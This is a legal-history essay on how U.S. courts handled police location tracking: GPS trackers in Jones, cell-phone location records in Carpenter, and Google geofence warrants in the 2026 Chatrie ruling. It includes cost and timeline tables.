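Forest Service officers investigating marijuana growers in Montana put a GPS tracker under a suspect's vehicle, and in August 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that they had not needed a warrant. The appeal has a 1998 docket number, so officers first used such a tracker in 1998 or earlier.

The press began reporting on the method that autumn. In Spokane, Washington, detectives put GPS trackers on the vehicles of William Bradley Jackson, whose nine-year-old daughter was missing. The logs led them to her grave and showed how long Jackson had spent at each of two grave sites. The Seattle Times' *Technology Pointed To Missing Girl's Father* (1999) reported that such devices cost $300 to $500 and were accurate to within 10 meters. Jackson's lawyer asked how far police would be allowed to go, and whether they would next put something in people's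 wallets and purses.

The Spokane detectives had warrants, but many agencies thought them unnecessary, according to Police Magazine's *State Supreme Court Debates Police GPS Tracking*. A Washington appeals court agreed with those agencies, comparing use of the trackers to cleaning the mud off Jackson's license plates. The state's supreme court disagreed and required warrants for GPS trackers, but it upheld the conviction because the detectives had them. Stanford CIS (2003), an internet law center, explains that Washington's constitution has its own wording protecting a person's "private affairs," and that police may observe without a warrant only what their own senses can detect from a lawful vantage point.

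| Year | Court | Did police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Federal appeals court for the western states | No |
| 2002 | Washington State appeals court | No |
| 2003 | Washington State's supreme court | Yes, under the state constitution |
| 2007 | Federal appeals court in Chicago | No |
| 2009 | New York's highest court | Yes, under the state constitution |
| January 2010 | Federal appeals court for the western states | No, even for a car in the owner's driveway |
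| May 2010 | Federal appeals court in St. Louis | No, for a reasonable time, if the car was parked in public |
| August 2010 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Yes, for four weeks of tracking |

For most of the decade, Seattle detectives needed a warrant to track a car, but FBI agents in the same city did not. Most courts that required no warrant relied on *Knotts*. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the Chicago ruling, allowed the tracker but left open whether the same rule would apply to dragnet surveillance, since GPS might one day do the work of ten million extra police officers tailing every car in the country.

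According to Dempsey's *The Path to ECPA Reform* (2013), Congress lost interest for most of a decade after the September 11 attacks in updating the 1986 surveillance law, so the issue moved to the courts.

### Twenty-eight days in Jones

The federal split reached the Supreme Court through the case of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom the FBI and local police suspected of dealing cocaine. According to *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents got a warrant in 2005 to put a tracker on his wife's Jeep within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, so the Court treated the tracking as done without a valid warrant. Over 28 days the device sent more than 2,000 pages of location data, which helped link Jones to a house containing $850,000 in cash and 97 kilograms of cocaine. The trial judge excluded only the data recorded while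 the Jeep was parked in the garage next to Jones's home. A jury convicted Jones, and the judge imposed a life sentence, which the appeals court overturned in August 2010.

In January 2012 all nine justices agreed that the agents had conducted a search, but they split over why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five, held that the government had physically intruded on Jones's property to get information, and that such an intrusion would have counted as a search when Americans adopted the Fourth Amendment. In his view, *Katz* had added the privacy test to this older protection without replacing it. He saw no conflict with *Knotts*, because the suspects had bought the drum with the beeper already inside and Knotts had never contested its placement.

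Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three other justices, thought the majority had focused on a trivial contact with the car and ignored the four weeks of tracking. He argued that its rule would give no protection if police switched on a theft-recovery system that came with the car, or if the government persuaded manufacturers to build trackers into every vehicle. He would have asked what people reasonably expect. In his view, they accept that police may follow them for a while, but they don't expect officers to secretly record every movement of their car for a month, at least for most crimes. He did not say how long tracking could last before it became a search, only that the agents had passed that point before the fourth week ended.

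Scalia asked why four weeks of tracking was too long, and whether two days would be too long for a man suspected of selling stolen electronics. Alito answered that police who are unsure can always seek a warrant. This is sensible advice to police, but it gives trial judges no rule for deciding how long is too long.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion and also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices shared that view, although it was not the ruling. She was also concerned about short-term tracking, because even a short GPS record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a union meeting, and the government can store it and search it years later. She also thought the third-party doctrine was ill suited to a time when people hand over so much information in the course of ordinary tasks.

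The justices did not decide in *Jones* whether police need a warrant. The government argued that even if tracking was a search, it was a reasonable one because agents had probable cause to suspect Jones, but it had not raised the point in the lower court, so the Supreme Court refused to consider it. It is safer to treat the question as open. *Karo* had called warrantless searches presumptively unreasonable, which supports reading *Jones* as requiring a warrant, but it also listed cars among the exceptions, because police with probable cause may often search a car without a warrant.

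### When following someone was expensive

Alito's opinion suggests why *Knotts* had done so little harm for so long. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important case could justify. Sotomayor added that because GPS tracking is cheap and secret, it avoids two ordinary checks on police, limited resources and public hostility.

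Neither justice gave figures. Bankston and Soltani estimated what federal agents would spend to track one car around the clock for 28 days, assuming an agent's time cost $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper, with two agents in one car | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |

The GPS figure covers a $40 monthly subscription and four hours of labor for two agents to install the device and later remove it. By these figures, a beeper cut the cost of covert pursuit by a little over half, and a GPS tracker cut it by a factor of 770. "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes a rule of thumb that a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule fits the cases, since it allows beepers but not GPS trackers.

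"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes that a new tracking method counts as a search if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one, and concedes that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Its estimates also leave out equipment and the time agents spend reading the data. For a single day it puts GPS at $10 an hour and a beeper at $113, just over the threshold. If an agent spends one hour reading that day's log, the GPS cost rises to about $12 an hour and the ratio falls to about nine, so the tracking would no longer count as a search. Over 28 days, with an hour of reading for each day, GPS is still more than 40 times cheaper. The paper's case is therefore strong for the kind of tracking in *Jones* and weak for a day or two.

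The cost argument also explains why a precedent can become more permissive without any judge changing it. *Knotts* allowed tracking that officers could afford to do only occasionally, but the same ruling let them track almost anyone with a $240 tracker.

Police widely adopted the cheaper method. In a survey of more than seventy agencies that the Police Executive Research Forum, a research group, published in 2012, 83 percent said they used GPS to track suspects. *Jones* therefore came after GPS tracking had become routine but while police were still using it. The ruling led the FBI to replace trackers with teams of six to eight agents in many cases, according to a March 2012 news report that Bankston and Soltani cite. At $50 an hour per agent, a team cost $300 to $400 an hour for work that a tracker had done for cents.

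### The lags, and an early answer of no

For beepers, *Knotts* is the best exposure date, because few people outside the courts would have read the appeals rulings of the 1970s.

| Start date (beepers) | To *Karo*, for homes (1984) | To a warrant rule for public roads (open, to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1975 or earlier) | At least 9 years | At least 51 years |
| *Knotts* (1983) | 1 year | At least 43 years |

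GPS tracking arguably became public with the Spokane news reports of 1999 or, since those were mostly regional, with the Washington ruling of 2003.

| Start date (GPS trackers) | To *Jones* (2012) | To a warrant rule (open, to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1998 or earlier) | At least 14 years | At least 28 years |
| Spokane reports (1999) | 13 years | At least 27 years |
| Washington ruling (2003) | 9 years | At least 23 years |

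Neither table gives *Knotts* an end date, because the decision restricted nothing. But the Supreme Court considered beepers about eight years after their first documented use, heard the objections and gave reasons for its answer. Eight years is quick if catching up means noticing a technology and considering it. Someone who agrees with Rehnquist would say that the law had caught up by 1983, and that the open case in the first table reflects a decision rather than a delay.

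That reading works for beepers, but lower courts also used the decision to approve GPS trackers, which the justices had never considered. The Court did not return to tracking on public roads for 29 years. *Olmstead*, an early refusal to restrict wiretapping, similarly governed for 39 years. An early ruling can delay later responses because critics then have to overcome a precedent as well as the government's arguments.

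*Knotts* was easier to get past than *Olmstead* because Rehnquist had explicitly left the question of dragnet surveillance for later, saying there would be "time enough then" to decide it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on that reservation when it ruled for Jones in 2010, and Sotomayor cited it in her opinion. But nobody was responsible for noticing when the time had come. The Court had to wait for a defendant with a suitable case, and by then most of the surveyed police agencies had trackers.

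## Cell-phone location records

The agents in *Jones* had to attach a tracker to a car. A cell phone sends its position to the phone company wherever its owner takes it, and the company keeps a log. Police who want to know where someone is, or where he was months ago, can ask the company. American police were tracking phones by the early 1990s. The Supreme Court did not require a warrant until 2018, and then only for some of the logs.

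### How a phone leaves a trail

A cell phone is a two-way radio that works within a network of towers, each serving an area called a cell. While the phone is on, it scans for the strongest signal about every seven seconds and sends the tower a set of codes identifying the phone and its owner, so that the network can route calls to it. As the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained in *In re Application for Pen Register and Trap/Trace Device* (2005), this happens automatically, even when nobody is using the phone, and on a different channel from the one carrying the caller's voice.

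Most towers carry three or six antennas, each covering a wedge of the land around it. The phone company records which antenna a phone used and when, for its own purposes, such as finding gaps in coverage and billing customers who roam onto another network, according to *Location Tracking and Digital Data* (Caminker, 2019). Caminker, a law professor, had argued the government's side of the 2018 case in a lower court. *The Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age* (Hecht-Felella, 2021) reports that calls, text messages and data connections all create entries, which companies keep for up to five years.

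Each entry places the phone within a wedge-shaped area rather than at an address. In 1994, a cell in a crowded freeway area was usually a few miles across, and technicians could trace a phone only during a call. Federal rules then required companies to locate emergency callers. By the end of 2005, companies that relied on equipment in the handset had to place two-thirds of those calls within 50 meters. Ordinary logs remained much less precise. Those in the 2018 case, from about 2011, placed the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

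Police can ask a phone company for existing location logs, or they can have the company report a phone's position as the phone moves. The logs let police trace a person's movements from before they suspected him. Live tracking can also produce data the company would not otherwise have, because technicians can send the phone a signal, known as a ping, that makes it respond with its location.

In 1986 Congress wrote separate rules for watching people in real time and for obtaining existing records. The table follows the comparison in *The Cell Phone Donut Hole in the Tracking Device Statute* (Smith, 2021) and includes later amendments. Stephen Smith is the former federal magistrate judge whose account of legal lags appeared earlier.

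| Method | What officials must show | Longest order |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap | Probable cause, plus Title III's extra conditions | 30 days |
| Tracking device | Probable cause | 45 days |
| Stored customer records | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records relevant | No limit set |
| Pen register | A government lawyer's certificate of relevance | 60 days |

None of these rules mentioned cell phones, and for years lawyers argued over which of them applied.

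### The clause of 1994

Law professor Susan Freiwald and Smith wrote in 2018 that police had been secretly turning phones into tracking devices "for well over a quarter century", according to the abstract reprinted in the American Judges Association's *Want To Know More About The Law Of Digital Privacy?*. By that account, the practice began in 1993 or earlier.

A famous example came in June 1994, when O.J. Simpson, a former football star wanted for two murders, fled in a friend's Ford Bronco. Los Angeles police got a court order, and technicians at the phone company AirTouch monitored calls to and from the phone in the car. A witness spotted the Bronco, but experts told the Los Angeles Times that the phone would have revealed Simpson's location if he had kept using it (*Fugitive Relied On and Was Undone by Cellular Phone*).

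Four months later Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required phone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. One clause barred companies from giving a customer's physical location to officials acting "solely" on pen register authority. The Act also raised the standard for obtaining stored customer records to the one in the table, to prevent what a House report called "fishing expeditions".

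The 1994 clause barred officials from obtaining location data "solely" through a pen register order, the weakest kind, but did not specify what else they needed. Prosecutors argued that they could meet the requirement by combining a pen register order with a stored-records order, and they asked judges for both in one document. They noted that the Patriot Act of 2001 had extended pen registers to "routing" and "signaling" information, and argued that this now included location data because the network uses a phone's location to route its calls. In their view, the stored-records order supplied the additional authority, and the pen register order let them collect new data for 60 days. Neither order allowed live tracking by itself, but prosecutors claimed that the two together did, without probable cause.

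### The magistrates' refusals

These applications went to magistrate judges, the junior federal judges who handle most warrant requests. In August 2005 James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, published an opinion refusing prosecutors live location data without probable cause. In October Smith did the same in Houston, though he granted prosecutors the suspect's past location records, which he thought fitted the rule for stored records.

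The prosecutors told Smith that a phone was not a tracking device because its location data were too imprecise. They added that if a phone counted, so would credit cards and landline phones, which can also show where a person is. Smith answered that Congress had defined a tracking device as one that "permits the tracking" of movement, with no minimum precision. A credit card shows where someone was at the time of a purchase, whereas a phone shows him moving from place to place. He also pointed out that, on the prosecutors' theory, agents could avoid tracking warrants altogether by hiding cell phones instead of beepers in drums of chemicals.

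Smith's other argument was based on the structure of the 1986 law, which limits how long wiretaps and pen registers may run and lets judges extend them, but has no such provisions for stored-records orders. He inferred that Congress meant those orders to work like a request for documents, which covers only documents that exist.

The prosecutors also relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, reasoning that a caller gives his location to the phone company just as he gives it the number he dials. The judge doubted this, because a phone sends its location without its owner's knowledge. He cited a 2004 federal appeals court ruling that made the same distinction. In that case, drug agents had lost sight of a suspect, so they dialed his phone several times without letting it ring and used Sprint's data to see which towers it reached. The appeals court still allowed the evidence, because the man had been on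 public highways.

### Why nobody appealed

Other magistrate judges disagreed with one another about live tracking, but until 2010 no appeals court ruled on what the government had to show to get a tracking order. Smith (2012), in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, attributes the delay to the secrecy of the orders, which left nobody both able and willing to appeal.

The person under surveillance had the strongest reason to object to the order but did not know about it. The phone company knew, but its own privacy was not at stake and the government paid most of its costs. The government could appeal a magistrate's refusal, which bound no other judge, but losing the appeal would have bound every judge in the region. Prosecutors could instead wait for a different magistrate to come on duty. As of 2012, they had not appealed any refusal of live tracking.

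Judges had to seal pen register orders. The law did not require them to seal stored-records orders, but prosecutors routinely combined the two requests, so the sealing rule covered both. From 1995 to 2007 the Houston magistrates issued 3,886 surveillance orders that were to stay sealed "until further order of the court". In 2008, all but about eight of them (99.8 percent) were still sealed.

Smith extrapolated from court dockets in Houston and two other districts to estimate that federal magistrates issued more than 30,000 secret surveillance orders in 2006. The figure covers every kind of order under the 1986 law, not just those for location, and he assumed that Houston's mix of cases was typical. In Just Security's *Are US Courts Going Dark?*, he guessed that state and federal courts together might issue more than half a million a year, but said that nobody really knew. For comparison,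 cell phone companies received about 1.3 million requests for customer data of all kinds in 2011, according to IAPP's *Judge Describes Secret Surveillance Docket* (2012).

Most of the people tracked may never have faced charges. In a freedom of information case, the Justice Department listed only 255 prosecutions, over about seven years, in which it had obtained phone location data without showing probable cause. Smith compared that number with the thousands of location orders he believed magistrates had issued in the same period, and inferred that the government had tracked far more law-abiding people than criminals. Although no public record could disprove his inference, it is weaker than it looks because agents may get several orders for one suspect, and some orders concern criminals whom prosecutors never manage to charge.

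Secrecy affected Congress too, because the law did not require a count of orders for stored records. The best evidence of police practice came from the ACLU, whose affiliates sent more than 380 records requests to state and local agencies in August 2011. Almost all of the about 250 police departments that replied said they tracked cell phones, and only a tiny minority said they always got a warrant. A summary in the Office of Justice Programs' *Cell Phone Technology and Physical Surveillance* advised police that the law gave no clear guidance, that Congress would probably legislate, and that they should follow the rulings of their local courts in the meantime.

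### Appeals courts and states, 2010 to 2017

The federal appeals courts all reached much the same answer when they ruled on stored location records, but several states had by then chosen a different one.

| Year | Court or legislature | Did police need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Federal appeals court in Philadelphia | No, but a magistrate could insist on one |
| 2013 | Montana and Maine legislatures | Yes |
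| 2013 | New Jersey's supreme court (live tracking) | Yes, under the state constitution |
| 2013 | Federal appeals court in New Orleans | No |
| 2014 | Massachusetts's highest court | Yes, under the state constitution, for two weeks of records |
| 2015 | Federal appeals court in Atlanta | No |
| 2016 | Federal appeals court in Richmond | No |
| 2016 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati | No |
| 2017 | Federal appeals court in Denver | No |

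The judges were less united than the results suggest. In both the Atlanta and Richmond federal appeals courts, a three-judge panel first decided that police needed a warrant, and the full court then overturned the decision. Most judges who voted against requiring a warrant thought that *Smith v. Maryland* left them no choice.

State judges could avoid that precedent by interpreting their own constitutions, and legislators could ignore it. As with GPS trackers, though, state rules did not bind federal agents, who could still get the records with a court order. Congress could have removed this difference, and it held hearings in 2010, 2011 and 2013 and considered several bills, but it did not pass a warrant requirement.

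### Carpenter's 127 days

In April 2011 police arrested four men over a series of armed robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Michigan and Ohio. One confessed and gave the FBI the phone numbers of others, including Timothy Carpenter. The government got court orders for Carpenter's location records under the stored-records rule, without showing probable cause. It asked the phone company MetroPCS for 152 days of records and received 127. It asked Sprint, whose network the phone had used in Ohio, for seven days and received two. The records contained 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day.

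The records put Carpenter's phone within half a mile to two miles of several of the robberies at about the time they happened. This supported testimony that he was usually the lookout. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to more than 116 years in prison.

The appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree before it takes up a question, but Caminker notes that it agreed to hear this case without such a split. Five justices had already written in *Jones* that long-term tracking of a car invades a driver's privacy.

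In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for Carpenter in *Carpenter v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that the government invades it when it obtains a week or more of phone location records. He thought phone tracking was in some ways worse than GPS tracking of cars, because people carry phones into homes, doctors' offices and political meetings, and police can use the phone companies' logs to look back over years.

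The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, arguing that the records belonged to companies that had collected them from a willing customer. Roberts declined to apply it for two reasons. First, a list of dialed numbers or a bank slip reveals fairly little, whereas months of location points show a person's family, political and religious ties. Second, people do not share their location voluntarily in any ordinary sense, because carrying a phone is close to a necessity and the phone creates records without its owner doing more than switching it on.

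The four dissenters wrote separate opinions totaling 115 pages. Justice Anthony Kennedy stressed how imprecise the records were. In a city, each record placed a phone within an area of a dozen to several hundred blocks, and rural records could be 40 times less precise. Roberts replied that the Court had to take account of more precise systems already in use or in development, as it had failed to do with GPS in *Knotts*.

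Kennedy and Justice Samuel Alito also argued that Carpenter had no more claim to the phone company's logs than a depositor has to his bank's records, which the Court had refused to protect in 1976. This argument is harder to answer, because adults today can hardly do without a bank account, and years of card payments reveal a great deal about someone's life and whereabouts. Roberts left the bank records case in place and described location data as a category of its own. The distinction depends mostly on how much the data reveal and how little choice people have about creating them, and both are matters of degree.

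Alito predicted a "blizzard of litigation", partly because officials had long obtained business records with subpoenas, which require no probable cause. Ohm (2019) writes in *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter* that before *Carpenter*, the Court had never required police to get a warrant to make a business hand over records it had compiled about its customers for its own use. Ohm welcomed the change and expected it to extend to fitness trackers, connected cars and web browsing histories.

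### What the Court left open

Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not cover live tracking, security cameras, or tower dumps, which are lists of every phone that connected to a tower during a certain period. He did not say whether police could get less than a week of records without a warrant. The seven-day figure matches the government's request to Sprint, and he did not present it as the point at which privacy protection begins.

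Lower courts had to fill these gaps, and *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey in the Texas Law Review, shows that they reached opposite answers. One New York trial court held that obtaining two days of records was not a search. Another held that obtaining three days was, because three is not much less than seven. In *Sims v. State*, a Texas court decided that less than three hours of live tracking was too little to count as a search. In *State v. Muhammad*, judges refused to set a limit in hours, because an officer cannot know in advance whether the tracking will exceed it. In 2026, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling extended *Carpenter* to location records held by Google.

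Live tracking is probably the largest gap. Smith thought in 2021 that it had become the most common surveillance that courts authorize, with more orders a year than wiretaps and pen registers combined. Prosecutors often get a warrant for it, but the kind they need is disputed. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled in *United States v. Ackies* that a cell phone is not a tracking device, so agents could use a warrant for stored records to follow one live. Smith objects that such a warrant lacks a tracking warrant's geographical limits and its requirement to notify the target.

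### What 857 judgments did with Carpenter

*Carpenter* led to the surge of litigation that Justice Alito had predicted in his dissent. Tokson (2021), in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*, read and coded all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the decision from June 2018 to the end of March 2021. Of these, 399 substantively applied it to a search claim.

| Judgments | Number |
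|---|---|
| All that applied *Carpenter* | 857 |
| Applied it in substance to a search | 399 |
| Decided yes or no whether there had been a search | 217 |
| Avoided that question by relying on good faith | 144 |

Judges mostly accepted the decision, and almost none criticized it openly. Of the 217 rulings on whether a search had occurred, 29 relied on a strong form of the third-party doctrine that is hard to reconcile with the decision, and that share fell over time. Judges considered the amount of data in 116 of these rulings and how revealing it was in 93, and both factors were closely linked to the outcome. In 61 rulings, they considered whether the person had disclosed the data automatically or by choice. This factor went against the defendant in 82.6 percent of those rulings, which suggests that judges saw most uses of technology as more voluntary than carrying a phone.

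In 144 of the 399 judgments (36.1 percent), courts applied the good-faith exception and admitted the evidence. Most of these cases concerned phone location records that police had obtained without a warrant, the practice the Court had condemned. The officers had followed the stored-records law, and the good-faith exception also covers police who reasonably relied on a statute. Even in 2020 and 2021, judges decided about 30 percent of cases this way. Courts also admit the evidence when they find no search, so 144 is a minimum for the number of cases in which the evidence was admitted. In 2019 the appeals court upheld Carpenter's own conviction on good-faith grounds, despite his victory.

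Those officers would have learned little from having the records excluded, since they had done what Congress told them to do. Tokson worries that if police can use evidence from a new method by pointing to an old, general statute, they have a reason to try the method before any court has considered it. That concern seems valid where the statute barely addresses the method. It is less persuasive for stored location records, because six federal appeals courts had approved the practice before the Supreme Court ruled against it.

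### The lags

The 1994 clause counts as the first national rule on the method, though it ruled out only one kind of order. *Carpenter* requires a warrant for a week or more of stored records. Whether live tracking requires a warrant is still unsettled.

| Start date | To the 1994 Act | To *Carpenter* (2018) | To a warrant rule for live tracking (open, to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use (1993 or earlier) | At least 1 year | At least 25 years | At least 33 years |
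| Simpson chase (1994) | 4 months | 24 years | At least 32 years |
| Magistrates' rulings (2005) | Act came 11 years earlier | 13 years | At least 21 years |
| First state laws (2013) | Act came 19 years earlier | 5 years | At least 13 years |

For judging courts and Congress, 2005 is a fairer date of exposure than 1994, because the 2005 rulings disclosed the legal theory. Newspaper readers learned in 1994 that police could follow a phone, but they could not have learned how often police did it or on what legal authority. The date of first use is also uncertain. The Simpson case involved live tracking, and police may have begun requesting stored records later. If so, 25 years overstates the lag for the records that *Carpenter* protects.

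*Carpenter* came 24 years after the 1994 Act. It took 11 years for a magistrate to publish a refusal, five more for an appeals court to rule on the standard, and another eight for the Supreme Court to decide. Sealed orders explain much of the delay in the first 16 years, because they kept the question from everyone who might have contested it. They explain little of the last eight, when the practice was public and the main obstacle was *Smith v. Maryland*, which lower courts could not overrule.

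The early delay came partly from secrecy and partly from how limited cell-phone tracking still was. In 1994 only about 18 million Americans had cell phones, and phone companies could trace them only during calls and only to within a few miles. Police often pinpointed callers with their own radio scanners, but only from nearby and during a call. A court that considered the question then would have seen a much less intrusive method than later courts did, and might have approved it, setting a precedent that later judges had to follow, as happened with beepers.

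Sealed orders also influenced which practice the Court considered. Prosecutors had shown Carpenter's records to a jury, so he knew about them and could object. Someone whom police track in real time but never charge has no criminal case in which to object, and even a defendant may see only what agents found when they reached him. Investigations do not need this much secrecy for this long. After finding that nearly all of Houston's old orders were still sealed, Smith began to limit the sealing of his own orders to 180 days, with extensions for ongoing investigations.

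## Geofence warrants

With a geofence warrant, police start with a place and a time, and a company tells them which of its users were there. The company was usually Google. In Timothy Carpenter's case, by contrast, the FBI already had his phone number when it asked where his phone had been. The Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in June 2026, ten years after police first used them and eleven months after Google lost the ability to answer them.

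### From a place to a name

The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that logged wherever a user's phone went. More than 500 million people worldwide had switched it on, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States*. The service estimated a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. It kept running when the phone was idle, and after the user had deleted the app he used to turn it on. Users could view, edit or delete their logs. But according to Resch, in *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, Google kept everyone's logs together on its own servers, in a database known inside the company as Sensorvault. That made it possible to search all of them at once.

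As police requests multiplied, Google worked out a three-step procedure with law enforcement officials.

1. Police mark an area on a map, usually a circle around the crime scene, and choose a period of time. Google gives them the positions of every logged phone in that area, without names.
2. Police pick out the phones that interest them. Google supplies more data on those phones, usually for a longer period and including places outside the circle, still without names.
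3. Police narrow the list again, and Google gives them the names, email addresses and phone numbers of the users who remain.

Geofence warrants can produce a suspect where police have none, but only by looking at everyone who was nearby. They can also miss the offender, who may not have switched the location service on. Justice Elena Kagan noted in *Chatrie* that nobody is sure how often the method works.

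Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, which is the date of first use. In April 2019, The New York Times described Google's location database and how police used it. *Geofence Warrants*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that Google published its own counts in August 2021 after pressure from the group and its allies. The number of geofence warrants rose from 982 in 2018 to 8,396 the next year, and reached 11,554 in 2020. The 2020 figure is nearly three times the number of wiretap orders that American judges issued in 2015, the peak year for wiretaps. Slashdot's *Google Says Geofence Warrants Make Up One-Quarter Of All US Demands* quotes a press report that federal agencies accounted for only 4 percent of the total. State and local police had made the method routine within about three years of the first warrant.

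### Nineteen phones in Midlothian

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man handed a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, a note demanding $100,000. When she said she could not get at that much, he drew a gun, made the manager open the safe, and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed him coming from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a cell phone. Police learned nothing more about him. On June 14 they applied to a Virginia magistrate for a geofence warrant covering a circle with a 150-meter radius, an area of about 17 acres that included the church.

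| Step | Period | Area | What Google gave police | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | Inside the circle | Positions, no names | 19 |
| Two | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | Anywhere | Positions, no names | 9 |
| Three | No new positions | None | Names and contact details | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right afterward. Further police work led to charges. Justice Samuel Alito noted that the evidence at stake might include a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and a confession.

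In identifying Chatrie, police saw two hours of eight other people's movements and learned the names of two of them. Three of the nine logs showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The officers had first asked for further data and account details for all 19 users, and they shortened the list only because Google insisted. The magistrate had signed one warrant covering all three steps, and it set no criteria for choosing among the users.

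### Courts in disagreement

Judge M. Hannah Lauck ruled in March 2022 that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment because police lacked probable cause to search each person in the circle, but she admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. In *The Fourth Amendment and Geofence Warrants*, Kerr (2022), a law professor who specializes in the Fourth Amendment, believed this was the first opinion on such warrants by a federal judge above the rank of magistrate. He criticized its reasoning, suggesting that there might have been no search at all and that warrants for such data could be much broader than Lauck allowed.

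In July 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled 2–1 that there had been no search. The majority reasoned that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google and that police had seen only two hours of it.

A month later the federal appeals court in New Orleans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Smith*, a case about the robbery of a mail carrier in Mississippi. It held that obtaining Location History is a search and that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid, because Google must look through every user's log before police have named anyone. Under that reasoning, careful drafting could not make a geofence warrant valid. Here too, the court let prosecutors keep their evidence because police had acted in good faith. For a few months in 2024, no geofence warrant could be valid in Texas, while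 police in Virginia could get two hours of the same data without one.

The full Richmond court reheard Chatrie's case and in 2025 divided evenly on whether there had been a search. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) describes a middle position, held by Judge Berner and several colleagues, that police needed no warrant for the unnamed data in step one but did need one for steps two and three. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the New Orleans ruling, then took up Chatrie's case in 2026.

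### Kagan's opinion and Alito's dissent

Six justices held on June 29, 2026, that police had searched Chatrie's data. Kagan wrote for five of them and relied mainly on *Carpenter*. Location History was far more precise than the phone company records in that case and typically recorded a position 720 times a day, about seven times as often. Users also treated the log as a personal journal, whereas few people know that phone companies keep tower records.

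The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much. Its lawyers said a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the patient went. Kagan answered that even one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer can be private, and that police can draw a geofence around such a place, or around a political rally, and see who came. She added that the Fourth Amendment has never required a minimum amount of intrusion, noting that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes.

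The government's lawyer also conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know beforehand where the data will lead, so whether they are conducting a search cannot depend on what they find.

On the third-party doctrine, the government stressed that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan thought the share was probably higher, and noted that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, telling Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not explain how often or how precisely Google would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, so a rule that protected only what a phone does automatically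 would protect very little.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the privacy test from *Katz* as too vague for judges to apply. He treated the log as Chatrie's property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, the user could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law counts computer data as property. Gorsuch reasoned that Chatrie still owned the log after Google stored it, just as someone who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

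Alito, joined in different parts by Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the Court should have kept *Carpenter* within its limits of a week or more of data that people cannot avoid creating. He imagined a travel agency that kept a record of a customer's trips under a contract with him, and wrote that in the nineteenth century the customer could not have objected if a grand jury demanded the record. He also returned to the objection that bank records can be just as revealing and remain unprotected.

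Kagan's rule is easier for police to follow than one based on the number of hours, and the government had no good answer for when to start or stop counting. But the difficulty Alito identified remains in a different form. Judges no longer have to decide how much location data is too much, but they must still decide which other kinds of data are similar enough for the rule to cover them. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the opinion surprising and expansive, and thought people might now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

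### What the Court sent back

Chatrie's case now depends on whether the warrant was valid, a question the Court left to the Fourth Circuit. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have decided it immediately, because the magistrate had no say in how officers chose phones at steps two and three. In September, a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. On October 20, Mealey's reported that the court had scheduled argument (*4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026).

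Even a ruling against the warrant would probably not help Chatrie. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the appeals court will apply the good-faith exception again. Alito went further and called the Supreme Court's decision advisory, meaning that it could not affect the outcome. Kagan replied that the appeals court was free to reconsider good faith, and that the 1984 decision creating the exception lets courts settle the constitutional question first to guide police. Her answer is legally sound, and it also serves a practical need, because courts that always turned to good faith first might never decide whether a new method is lawful.

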